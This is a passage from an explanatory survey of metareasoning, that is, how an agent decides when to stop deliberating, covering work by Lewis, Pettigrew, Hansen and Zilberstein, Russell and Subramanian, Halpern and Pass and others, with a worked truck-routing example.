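Without such a guarantee, an agent can still estimate how much its credence would move if it kept thinking. A credence is resilient, whether it is high or low, if further thought probably wouldn't change it much. *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty* (Lewis, 2023) compares a coin toss with tomorrow's weather. Someone might give both heads and rain a credence of 50%, but checking the forecast could easily move their credence in rain to 90%, while hardly anything they could learn before the toss would change their credence in heads. More time to think can have the same effect as a forecast if the original credence was a snap judgment.

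Lewis's main example is someone deciding whether to go to medical school. Their credence that they should go is 0.6, and they expect a year of reflection to move it by about 0.2 in one direction or the other. They have roughly a 30% chance of deciding against it after the year, and Lewis thinks the year may be worth taking. Suppose they take the year and end up at 0.58, but now expect another year to move their credence by only 0.05. They are slightly less confident than before, and there is a 42% chance that medical school is the wrong choice. But the chance that a second year would change their mind is only about 6%, so they should go.

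The difference is even greater when measured by how much the thinking would improve the decision. If we assume Reflection and use the probability distributions Lewis suggests for the later credence, the first year raises the chance of making the right choice by about 9 percentage points, and the second by about a quarter of a point.

Someone who waits until they are 90% sure may wait forever, because on some questions their confidence will stay at 60% however long they think. Lewis recommends that they stop deliberating once their credence is resilient enough that acting sooner is worth more than the likely improvement in the decision.

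Very high credences are always fairly resilient if they satisfy Reflection. Lewis notes that someone who is 99% sure of rain on Friday can't also think there is a 20% chance of being only 60% sure in an hour. Even if they would otherwise become certain, their expected future credence would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. By the same arithmetic, the chance of falling to 60% or lower is at most 2.5%. Credences near the middle have no comparable limit, so an agent at 50% has to estimate its resilience in some other way.

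Lewis suggests looking at how much one's credence has moved so far. If the swings have been getting smaller, they will probably keep shrinking, and one can extrapolate to judge whether more thinking is worthwhile. The hardest case is a credence that keeps changing without settling, at 70% one morning, 40% that evening and 55% the next week. Lewis advises deciding once it is clear that the swings have stopped shrinking. Reflection also bears on which credence to use. If somebody's credence has swung between 40% and 70% for months, and they expect it to keep returning to about 55%, they should act on 55% even on a morning when their credence is 70%.

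### Acting on unfinished reasoning

In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) argues that an agent should stop inquiring when some other action, such as starting a different inquiry or making a sandwich, has higher expected utility than continuing. An agent that cares only about a particular decision can therefore have no reason to continue long before it knows the answer. If it also wants accurate credences for their own sake, it nearly always has more to gain from inquiry, and it stops only because the gain is too small to justify continuing.

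The agent may also fail to complete its plan. Pettigrew compares some inquiries to a course of dental work in which individual procedures make things worse and only the whole course makes them better. Before starting, the agent has to consider how likely it is to finish and how badly off it would be if it were interrupted halfway.

Staffel uses the term "transitional attitudes" for the opinions a thinker holds partway through reasoning and is reluctant to act on. Pettigrew thinks that people usually should act on them if they have to decide early. Suppose you planned to check four weather apps before packing, but your companion hurries you out after two. Packing according to what you believed before you checked any of them would ignore what you have learned. And if each check was worth making in its own right, then even before you started, you would have expected to do better by choosing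 after two checks than after none.

Pettigrew does find a few exceptions, including one based on an example of Timothy Williamson's. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points to one of the twelve hours. From a glance, you learn only that the hand points to the true hour or one of its neighbours, and you can't tell which three hours those are. If the hand points to 2, your evidence leaves 1, 2 and 3, so you become two-thirds confident that the hour is odd. If it points to 3, you become two-thirds confident that the hour is even. The glance always makes you more confident of the wrong answer about whether the hour is odd or even. If you have to bet on that immediately afterwards, you should ignore what you saw. The same glance is useful for a bet on whether the hand is between 1 and 6 or between 7 and 12.

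For logical reasoning, Pettigrew builds on an idea of Ian Hacking's. Before a student works out whether "if p, then if p then p" is a tautology, the formula could, for all she knows, be true or false in each of the two rows of its truth table, which gives four possibilities. It is a tautology in only one of them, so if she considers them equally likely, her credence that it is a tautology is 1/4. She then finds that it is true in the first row, which rules out two possibilities and raises her credence to 1/2. Finding that it is true in the second row raises her credence to 1. Her initial credences satisfy Reflection, because checking the first row was equally likely to move her credence to 1/2 or to 0, and the average of those is 1/4.

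On this model, a computation rules out possibilities just as an observation does, and Good's theorem applies to both. An agent can therefore reasonably act on a half-finished truth table. Pettigrew suspects that exceptions like the clock are even rarer in logic than elsewhere, because they usually depend on imprecise perception.

### True proofs in a misleading order

Logical reasoning has a different weakness, described in *All mathematicians are trollable*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The post considers a reasoner that, like Pettigrew's student, has credences over possibilities and uses Bayes' rule to eliminate some of them whenever it sees a proof. Someone who chooses which proofs to show it can push its credence in an undecided claim as high or as low as they like without showing it anything false.

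Suppose the reasoner has a 50% credence in a claim x. Because no program can correctly sort every provable statement from every refutable one, there will be some provable statement t that the reasoner doesn't yet recognise as true and considers at most 50% likely if x holds. Suppose it considers t exactly 50% likely if x holds. The manipulator shows it a proof that x implies t. This rules out the possibility that x is true and t is false, which had a probability of 25%. That leaves 25% for x and t both being true and 50% for x being false, so the reasoner's credence in x falls to 1/3. A second such proof lowers it to 1/5 and a third to 1/9. But t is a theorem, so every statement implies it, and the proofs have no bearing on x. Similar proofs about the negation of x would raise the credence again.

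These swings are compatible with Reflection. The reasoner's present credence can be the correct average over all the proofs it thinks it might see, yet be useless for predicting what will happen if someone selects the proofs. The main worry in the post is that reasoners might produce the same effect themselves by working through true considerations in an unlucky order. A claim that the reasoner will eventually prove could then look almost certainly false shortly before the proof.

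Later work found a way around the result. *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* presents a reasoner that nobody can manipulate in this way. It notes that logical induction is also immune, although a logical inductor's prices aren't exactly a Bayesian probability distribution. Those prices eventually settle, but the agent may have to act long before then.

One remedy suggested in response to the original post is to consider how the proofs were selected as well as what they prove. Someone shown only red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the person choosing them picked at random. The same applies to an agent's own search. If the booking program spent an hour looking only for routes that work, it would probably have found some encouraging ones even if nine trucks can't reach every address. It should raise its credence by less than if it had spent half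 the hour looking for obstacles and found none.

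## How can an agent choose when to stop without first thinking about that forever?

Before each minute of search, the truck firm's program could estimate how much that minute would improve its decision. But the estimate also takes time, and the program would need some way to decide how carefully to make it. Engineers usually avoid this problem by doing most of the work beforehand. They run a program on many earlier problems, record how good its answers are after each amount of time, and use that record to decide when it should stop on a new problem.

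### Performance profiles

Dean and Boddy named this kind of record a performance profile. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, use a version that gives the probability of each level of quality after each running time. The agent also needs to know how much an answer of quality q is worth if it arrives at time t. In many problems, this is the value of the answer itself minus a cost that depends only on the time:

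$$U(q,t) = U_I(q) - U_C(t).$$

Suppose the firm has booked its trucks and the program is now shortening their routes. The table shows the average amount the program saved on fuel on previous mornings, compared with the firm's standard routes. Each minute of computing and delay costs $3.

| Minutes | Average saving | Added by the last ten minutes | Cost of the last ten minutes | Saving minus total cost |
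|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| 20 | $160 | $60 | $30 | $100 |
| 30 | $195 | $35 | $30 | $105 |
| 40 | $215 | $20 | $30 | $95 |
| 50 | $225 | $10 | $30 | $75 |

The program should stop after thirty minutes, because the next ten would add $20 and cost $30. More generally, let Q(t) be the average value of the answer after time t and C(t) the total cost of that time. If both change smoothly, the difference between them is greatest where its slope is zero:

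$$Q'(t^*) = C'(t^*).$$

The agent should therefore stop when a little more thinking would improve the answer by only as much as it costs.

An agent can safely apply this rule one step at a time if each step improves the answer by no more than the last and has at least as large a downside. Many programs improve less steadily. As Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), algorithms often need a setup period that doesn't improve the answer. A route-planner can also stop finding improvements with one kind of change, then find more when it tries another. Looking only one step ahead can then make an agent stop too early, as it did when the booking program had two halves of the city to check.

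### Checking progress during the run

The average over past mornings may be a poor guide to this one. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore let the agent look at its answer during the run and decide again whether to continue. They use a profile that gives the probability Pr(q<sub>j</sub> | q<sub>i</sub>, Δt) that an answer of quality q<sub>i</sub> will have quality q<sub>j</sub> after a further time Δt. The agent starts from the last moment at which it could stop and works backwards. At each earlier moment, it compares stopping with continuing:

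$$V(q_i,t) = \max\Big\{U(q_i,t),\; \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

This method of working backwards is an example of dynamic programming.

Suppose the program can run for at most twenty minutes, each ten minutes costs $30, and the routes can save nothing, $100 or $200. If the program has saved nothing so far, ten minutes of work has a 25% chance of raising the saving to $100. If it has already saved $100, ten more minutes has a 90% chance of raising that to $200. A program that looks only ten minutes ahead won't start, because 0.25 × 100 − 30 = −$5. But if it reaches $100 in the first ten minutes, continuing is worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 − 30 = $160, so it should continue. If it has still saved nothing, it should stop. Starting is therefore worth 0.25 × 160 − 30 = $10, so the program should start.

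Checking can have a cost of its own, for example if the program has to pause to measure how good its routes are. Hansen and Zilberstein's full rule charges an amount C for each check. It also lets the agent choose how long to run before the next check, or whether to run for a set time and then act without checking:

$$V_c(q_i,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\,\max\Big\{\sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,U(q_j,t+\Delta t),\; \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V_c(q_j,t+\Delta t) - C\Big\}.$$

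In the example, running for twenty minutes without checking is worth $6.25. Checking halfway is worth $10 minus the cost of the check, so the program should check only if the check costs less than $3.75.

The agent does all of this arithmetic before the run, so during the run it only has to look up what to do. If checks carry no penalty, the number of operations grows in proportion to m²n, where m is the number of quality levels and n is the number of time steps. With 20 levels and 100 steps, that is about 40,000 operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

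Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if future improvement depends only on the present quality of the answer. That quality is often hard to measure. In their example of a salesman's tour of several cities, the shortest possible tour might have length 100 in one problem and 250 in another. A tour of length 260 would be close to the shortest in the second problem but far from it in the first, so its length alone doesn't show how good it is. Dividing by the length of the shortest tour would give a measure of quality, but finding that length requires solving the problem. For some problems, a program can at least calculate a limit on how far its answer is from the best one.

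### Tests of stopping rules

Russell and Wefald's Othello program was an early sign that an agent can choose its computations with little enough extra computation to benefit overall. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian credit Russell and Wefald with a general method for doing parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how each computation will affect its choice of action. They add that there is no reason to think the method's approximations are optimal.

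In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) tried a similar approach in medicine by building Protos, a program that decides when to stop refining the probabilities of different diagnoses and choose a treatment. In one case, the patient's symptoms could come from heart failure or low blood volume. Horvitz modeled the benefit of the right treatment as shrinking exponentially with delay, at a rate ten times higher for heart failure than for low blood volume. He tested how Protos responded when he doubled either rate, and ran similar analyses with two other medical networks, including one for breathing problems. He concluded that it can be worth using some of an agent's limited reasoning time to decide how best to reason. His evidence comes from simulated decisions, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

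Lin, Kolobov and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015). Their agent must cross a 100-by-100 grid where winds affect its movements. At each step, it can follow its current plan or pause to improve it, and both options have a cost. The planning algorithm keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal after each possible move, and lowers these limits as it plans. The agent assumes that another round of planning will lower them by no more than the last round did. It then estimates how likely another round is to change its next move, and how much cost that change would save.

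Lin and colleagues also ask how much an agent could gain from metareasoning in each setting. They define the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of following the starting plan, divided by the expected cost with the best possible mixture of planning and acting. Finding that mixture is infeasible, so they divide instead by the expected cost if the agent had the best plan from the start, which gives an upper limit on the gap.

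| Setting | Cost with the starting plan | Cost with the best plan | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winds, with various costs of planning | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Winds, with various costs of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very costly first square | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Agent drifts while planning, with few ways back | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Agent drifts while planning, with more ways back | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

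They ran each method 1,000 times in every condition. In the first two settings, their method always beat simpler rules, such as planning for a fixed number of rounds and then moving, even when they chose the best number in hindsight. When planning and moving on the first square both carried about ten times the usual penalty, the agent planned there for one round and then moved to where planning had a lower penalty.

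The method gained little when the wind blew the agent away from the goal as it planned. In that case, planning for one to three rounds at the start and never again was close to optimal. Lin and colleagues' agent often did well, but it sometimes drifted into squares it had never visited. It had no earlier planning to use there, so it had to plan again and drifted further. It did much better when the grid had more winds that could carry it back, even though the gap at the starting square was smaller. The gap at the start therefore doesn't fully predict how useful metareasoning will be.

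In principle, an agent should look more than one round ahead, as the two-step route-shortening example shows. When Lin and colleagues tried this, their agent performed poorly because each prediction relied on earlier predictions and the errors built up. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway and colleagues instead had an agent learn from practice how to value a computation. Their method combines a one-step estimate, which tends to be too low, with the value of perfect information, which is too high. It came close to the best possible performance on problems of when to stop, which options to examine and how to plan.

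### Deciding how to decide

In all of these methods, someone has already decided how the agent will judge when to stop. An agent that wanted to make that decision well for itself would face a regress, because it would have to think about how long to think, then about how long to spend on that question, and so on.

Lin and colleagues show how this regress arises even when metareasoning looks manageable. They prove that finding the best mixture of planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. In practice it still takes appreciably longer, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. Dividing that time well is an even harder problem. Their proof also constructs the metareasoning problem by running the planner until it finishes, so an agent that did this would solve its original problem before working out whether solving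 it was worthwhile.

Conitzer and Sandholm show that even simple metareasoning problems can be hard. They describe a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its truck routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it will save by spending any given time on each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, which saves 4 units. Like exact inference in Horvitz's medical networks, finding the best division of time is NP-hard in general. It is easy if each city has diminishing returns, because the company can then give each additional minute to the city where it will save most.

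The agent also doesn't know what its thinking will reveal, which makes the choice harder. In Conitzer and Sandholm's second example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or go home, which is worth 1. One site has a 1/8 chance of gold worth 5, another a 1/2 chance of silver worth 3, and the third a 1/2 chance of copper worth 2. If the robot digs and finds nothing, it gets 0. It has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the copper test two, and both are always right. The gold test takes two units and is right 14 times in 15. The robot should test for silver first. If that test finds silver, it should test for gold next, and otherwise for copper.

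Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test is NP-hard, even if the agent can examine each option at most once and the options can be worth only −1, 0 or 1. A related problem, choosing tests to find out what state the world is in, is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

These results are about finding the best policy in the worst case, and a good policy may be much easier to find. The robot's best policy is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for doing no tests. If the robot starts with copper or gold and then chooses well, it gets about 2.25 or 2.23, respectively. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from doing some sensible tests rather than from finding the ideal order.

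### Lipman's fixed point

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) asks whether the regress makes it inconsistent to describe a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide. In his example, an agent gets $100 if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, it gets nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. A model with only these two options would be incomplete, because the agent could also try to test the number on a computer. The agent might not know whether the computer can do this, so the model should also include ways to find out, such as buying a book of algorithms. But the agent may be uncertain about the book as well.

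Lipman treats each round of this as an operation F. It takes a set of options, works out what the agent is uncertain about, and adds every way the agent could reduce that uncertainty. The question is whether there is a set of options O that the operation leaves unchanged:

$$O = F(O).$$

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Applying F repeatedly may never produce one, even in the limit. At each level, the agent can investigate only the uncertainty at lower levels, so a procedure that uses a computation from level one, then one from level two, and so on without end doesn't belong to any finite level. Lipman proves that continuing past all the finite levels, as set theory allows, always leads to a fixed point, provided that no single computation draws on too many levels at once. The finite levels are enough for an agent with a limit on its number of computations, if each computation has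 finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels.

The economist works through these levels to make sure that the model includes everything the agent could do, but the agent doesn't have to. The agent takes whichever option seems best to it, which might be to choose 0 immediately. Lipman argues that we can therefore consistently say that a limited agent uses the "optimal" procedure, as long as "optimal" means the one that seems best to the agent.

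This answers the economist's question but gives the agent little help. Lipman proves that a suitable set of options exists but doesn't show how to construct it. He also takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given, though they may be badly wrong. So an agent that followed a foolish hunch about how long to search would still count as choosing optimally.

### Choosing without a calculation

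Another response is that an agent can act without first choosing how to decide. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz comes to this idea through a puzzle. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* (2017), he gives an argument that decision theory never recommends calculating if doing so lowers utility at all. Suppose booking ten trucks has an expected utility of 600 and booking nine has 500, and working this out lowers utility by 10. The calculation can only lead to one of the two bookings, so its expected utility is at most 590. The agent would do better to book ten trucks straight away.

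The argument assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the facts that determine how each option turns out. Schwarz thinks this is nearly always true, because the agent's own credences and utilities determine the result. But an hour spent looking for routes is more likely to end in booking nine trucks if nine are enough, so its result isn't independent of those facts. The argument therefore applies to working out which option is best given the agent's present credences, and doesn't rule out computations that would improve those credences.

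One way to resist the argument is to treat calculating as a way of reaching a decision, which the agent should compare with other ways, such as trusting its instincts. The agent then seems to need a way of choosing between them, then a way of choosing that way, and so on. Schwarz replies that people obviously don't make an infinite series of choices before they act. If the series can stop at some level, it could presumably have stopped one level earlier. Someone at a fork in the road can go left, go right or sit down and calculate without first choosing a method.

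Schwarz also considers the reply that the argument uses the wrong theory. Decision theory describes an ideal agent, which has nothing to calculate. It is unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right standard for an agent that does need to calculate, since that agent isn't ideal. Schwarz concludes that we need a good model of limited agents before we can say when they should calculate.

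The fork-in-the-road example shows that an agent *can* stop without first justifying its decision to stop, but not which agents stop at good times. Someone who always turns left without thinking avoids the regress but may often get lost.

### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian propose to judge an agent by its whole program, after considering three other standards. The first is perfect rationality, which means always doing what is best given the agent's information. Since choosing takes time, no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments. Under the second standard, a program must eventually return the choice that was best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard by finding the right move, yet take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The third, suggested by I. J. Good, is to maximise expected utility after subtracting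 the utility lost by deliberating. However, an agent that tries to do this separately for each decision may need a great deal of computation to choose the ideal amount of thinking.

Russell and Subramanian's own standard is bounded optimality. If M is a machine, L<sub>M</sub> the set of programs it can run, and E its environment, the agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,E),$$

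where V measures how well the agent does when the machine runs program l in that environment. The time the program spends thinking affects V because it delays the agent's actions. There is no need to charge for it separately, and no need for the program to justify its stopping rule.

Suppose the truck firm can choose between two programs for shortening its routes. One always stops after thirty minutes and makes an average of $105 a morning after costs. The other spends ten minutes predicting the ideal stopping time for that morning, then stops at that time. Its better timing raises the average to $125, but the ten minutes of prediction cost $30, which leaves $95. The firm should use the first program, even though it will stop at the wrong time on many mornings. If a faster prediction cost only $5, the second program would be better.

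Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines under time pressure, using an automated mail-sorting centre as an example. They also define a weaker standard for large problems, based on how computer scientists usually compare algorithms. Some programs meet this standard whatever the time pressure, so engineers can use them as parts of larger systems.

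*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) also studies the best programs for agents with little memory. One such agent receives unreliable signals about a changing world, such as a stock market, and has to keep deciding what to do. The paper models this agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and gives a family of quite simple automata whose payoff gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as the number of states grows, provided the world changes rarely enough.

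Bounded optimality moves the regress from the agent to its designer. Somebody still has to search the possible programs and decide when to stop searching. But the designer's search serves every decision the program will make, while an agent facing a single decision would use its search only once. A program is also optimal only for a particular environment. If the firm starts delivering in a new city, its thirty-minute rule may no longer be a good one, and the program can't infer when to stop there from the rule's having been optimal before.

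### Putting the cost of computation into the utility function

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, suggest a way to compare programs using ordinary expected utility. In their model, the agent chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine then chooses the act. The expected utility of machine M is

$$\sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,\mathcal{O}(M,s,t),\,\mathcal{C}(M,s,t)\big).$$

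Here t is the input, such as a number to test, and s is a possible state of the world. O is the machine's output in that state, and C is the machine's complexity, which can measure the time or memory it uses, or even how hard it is to think of that machine.

In one of their examples, the agent must decide whether a number below 2<sup>40</sup> is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but the agent loses 10 if the machine it uses runs for more than 2<sup>20</sup> steps. Suppose the agent is sure that a machine always gives the right answer, but thinks it has only a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running it is worth 10 − (1/3 × 10), or about 6.7. A machine that does the same work but passes just before the deadline if it has no answer is worth (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 1) = 7.

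This depends on the agent being uncertain. Halpern and colleagues point out that for any particular number, the best machine immediately prints the right answer and stops. An agent that knew all of mathematics would always choose that machine. The model therefore includes "impossible" states, in which a number that isn't prime counts as prime, or a machine finishes sooner than it really would. The agent's credences over these states represent its logical uncertainty.

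Halpern and Pass use the model to explain why people give more weight to early evidence. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and can read signals that are each right 70% of the time. It gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses 0.02 points for each signal it reads. If it goes with the majority, its chance of guessing correctly is 70% with one signal, 78% with three, 84% with five and 87% with seven. An agent that decides in advance how many signals to read should therefore read five and ignore the rest, even if later ones would contradict them. For similar reasons, two agents with slightly different initial beliefs may see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because one becomes confident enough to stop before the evidence starts to favor the other answer.

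In their model, information can also have value just because it makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe contains a number between 1 and 1,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's credences about the number, so on the usual definition this information has no value. But it reduces the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so the agent may be able to open the safe in time.

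Halpern and Pass still assume that the agent picks the machine with the highest expected utility, and comparing machines takes work. They can count the difficulty of finding a machine as part of that machine's complexity, but the agent then has to consider this difficulty for every machine it compares. Schwarz sees the model as a version of the view that agents first choose how to decide, and is not convinced that it addresses the central problem.

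### New options

More thinking can also turn up options that the agent hadn't considered. The booking program might find after an hour that it could hire nine trucks and a van. In *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, Douven (2002) objects that Bayesian decision theory treats the agent's options as given, and so leaves out features of the situation that matter when we judge whether the agent decided well. Douven argues that a theory can include these features and still be recognisably Bayesian.

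In standard stopping models, the agent chooses the best act from the same list before and after thinking, so these models can undervalue thinking when the list is incomplete. If the program has found an extra option in one out of twenty hours of planning, and such options have been worth $300 more on average than the best act it already had, it could add $15 to the value of another hour without knowing what the new option will be. A performance profile can include this benefit if it records how much money the program's final choices made on earlier mornings. But the program has to assume that it is about as likely to have missed a good option today as it was on those mornings.

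## What if the situation changes during thought, or the act cannot be undone?

The truck firm's program deducts a fixed amount for every minute of thinking, and a bad booking loses the firm one morning's profit. In many other decisions, a mistake is harder to put right. If an agent can't undo an act, changing its mind afterwards is useless. The situation may also change before the agent has finished thinking.

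### Waiting before an irreversible act

Suppose the firm is considering selling one of its depots. If the remaining depots can serve every address, which the program could work out from data it already has, the sale will gain $10,000. If they can't, it will lose $10,000. The program has a 60% credence that they can. If the sale is final, then selling today is worth, in thousands of dollars,

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

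The firm could instead wait a week while the program settles the question, and sell only if the sale was a good idea. The delay would hold up its other plans, which would cost it 1 whether or not it sold. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 - 1 = 5.$$

The firm should wait, even though selling today is better than never selling. Being able to postpone the decision is worth an extra 3, an amount economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this effect in 1974.

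Now suppose the firm can cancel the sale later at a total loss of 2. It can sell at once, let the program keep working, and cancel if the answer is bad. This is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 5.2,$$

which is slightly better than waiting. In general, acting first is better if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of undoing the act, is less than the cost of the delay. Here 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than 1. If cancelling cost 3, the product would be 1.2 and the firm should wait.

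Waiting can also be irreversible. If the sale is final but the buyer has probability q of walking away during the week, waiting is worth 6(1 − q) − 1. When q is above 50%, this is less than the 2 that selling today is worth, so the firm should sell today despite the 40% chance that it will regret the sale.

These sums also assume that a week of computing will settle the question, which is doubtful for some of the decisions that people most want advanced AI systems to think about carefully. Long reflection seems sensible before such a system does anything irreversible in an unfamiliar domain, but it corrects errors only by the standards the system already uses to recognise them. Missed deliveries would expose a mistake about routes, but no such feedback shows what a system should have believed before it had any evidence, or how much weight it should give to possibilities it hasn't thought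 of. A system with poor standards for these questions could reason carefully for years and reach a conclusion that its designers would reject on reflection. The designers may therefore need to examine some of those standards before leaving the rest of the thinking to the system.

### When caution leads to too much thinking, or too little

An agent that has only begun to think about a question may be able to narrow its credence only to a range, such as 30% to 50%, and not to a single number. One cautious approach is to judge each option by whichever credence in the range makes that option look worst. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies how long an agent with this attitude will gather information before an irreversible act.

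In their main model, search can confirm one possibility but never the other. One of their examples is a theorist trying to prove a theorem. If the theorem is true, a proof will turn up sooner or later, at a rate λ. If it is false, the search will find nothing. The theorist's credence p that it is true therefore falls for as long as the search fails:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose the theorist must eventually accept or reject the theorem, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Each hour of search subtracts 0.2, and λ is 0.1 per hour. Another hour has a chance of roughly 0.1 × p of finding a proof and preventing a wrong rejection, so it is worth about 0.1 × p × 10. This equals 0.2 when p is 20%, and the theorist should then give up. Someone who starts with a single credence of 40% reaches 20% after about 10 hours without a proof.

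By contrast, an ambiguity-averse theorist whose credences range from 30% to 50% goes by the top of the range, because the worst case is that the theorem is true and the search stops before finding the proof. The theorist continues until even that top credence has fallen to 20%, which takes about 14 hours.

With a wider range, from 30% to 70%, the same attitude would keep the theorist searching for about 22 hours. At the start, this looks like a mistake, because the worst case at that point is that the theorem is false and all that time is wasted. The theorist can foresee that their later self will make this mistake but can prevent it only by giving up early, which is also risky because the theorem may be true. In Auster and colleagues' solution, the theorist hedges by stopping at random. With these numbers, a theorist who finds no proof has about a one-in-six chance of rejecting the theorem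 during the first five hours, whereas someone with a single credence of 50% would search for 14 hours.

If the theorist could fix a stopping time at the start, they would choose about 17 hours, which gives the same expected payoff whether or not the theorem is true. The problem therefore comes from combining worst-case reasoning with the freedom to reconsider. An agent that uses single credences and updates them by Bayes' rule avoids it. Still, the result shows that a cautious agent may not always think longer before doing something irreversible.

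### Planning on the move

Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, call an environment static if it can't change while the agent deliberates, and dynamic if it can. They mention MYCIN, an early program that advised on infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection for certain, MYCIN couldn't decide until then, but a doctor often has to start treatment based on early signs.

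An agent doesn't always have to choose between thinking and acting, because it can often do both at once. A robot fetching a drink can plan its next move while it makes the current one, and the person waiting cares only about when it arrives. O’Ceallaigh and Ruml, in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, describe a route-planner that tries to minimise this total time. After each round of search, it has a move α that looks best and a rival move β. The robot can make move α, or it can stand still for a time t while the planner searches further. Let X<sub>α</sub> and X<sub>β</sub> be the journey times that the planner would estimate for the two moves after that extra search. Standing still is worthwhile if

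$$E\big[\max(0,\; X_\alpha - X_\beta)\big] > t.$$

This is the value of computation again, measured as the time a search saves minus the time it takes. Suppose the robot estimates that going left will take 20 seconds and going right 22. Another round of search will change the estimate for going left to 16 or 24, with equal chance, and won't change the estimate for going right. If the new estimate is 24, the robot will go right instead and save 2 seconds, so the search saves 1 second on average. The robot should stand still to search only if the search takes less than 1 second.

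The planner also decides how much of an unfinished plan to carry out. Its search usually finds a path several moves long that ends at the edge of the area it has explored. If the robot commits to the whole path, the planner gets more time to search while the robot moves, but the robot may pass a junction where a better route branches off. In O'Ceallaigh and Ruml's method, the robot commits to the moves up to the first junction where further search seems worth more than the work of repeating part of the search from there.

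They compared several methods on four small maps. The table gives the total time to reach the goal, in moves.

| Map | Plan the whole route first | Move without pausing to search | Choose when to pause | Choose when to pause and how far to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 241 |
| One long wall | 102 | 717 | 101 | 140 |
| Small scattered obstacles | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
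| Winding path with a quicker way round | 177 | 638 | 161 | 161 |

Planning everything first works very well on three of the maps but very badly on the one with scattered obstacles, where it spends most of its time comparing routes that are almost equally good. The methods that choose when to pause do reasonably well on all four. On larger problems, including a map from a commercial video game and a sliding-tile puzzle, the combined method matched or beat the real-time planner it was built on. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml acknowledge that their formula for how further search will change the estimates "seems remarkably poor", and they are surprised that the methods work so well.

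Pausing to think is safe only if the situation doesn't change in the meantime. One of the larger tests is a game about crossing traffic, which the agent cannot pause while it searches. In that test, the only benefit came from choosing how many moves to commit to.

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that keeps acting while it plans. It has a fast policy that picks a move almost instantly, and a slower planner that picks better moves the longer it searches. A third component, the gate, uses the current state of the game to choose whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. The fast policy plays until the planner finishes. The planner simulates those fast moves too, so it plans for the position the game will have reached by then.

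The gate, which decides how long to think, takes far less time to run than the planner, so it adds almost no delay. Muppidi and colleagues trained it by trial and error, with no explicit penalty for thinking. The game kept running during each search, and the gate learned from the scores when a longer search was worthwhile. It beat the best fixed planning time by about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake and by 65% in a real-time version of Tetris. The planner did the same amount of searching per frame at every setting, so the improvement came from dividing the search better between decisions.

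In Pac-Man, the gate planned briefly when a ghost was near and longer when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it planned briefly on empty boards and longest on crowded ones. A nearby ghost and a crowded board are both dangerous, but the ghost may catch a player that is still planning, while on a crowded board a badly placed piece does more harm than a short delay. An agent deciding whether to think longer therefore has to consider both the stakes and how quickly the situation will get worse.

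All this requires the planner to predict what will happen while it thinks. Muppidi and colleagues gave their planner a perfect simulator of each game, but a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have a perfect simulator of its surroundings.

### Reconsidering a plan

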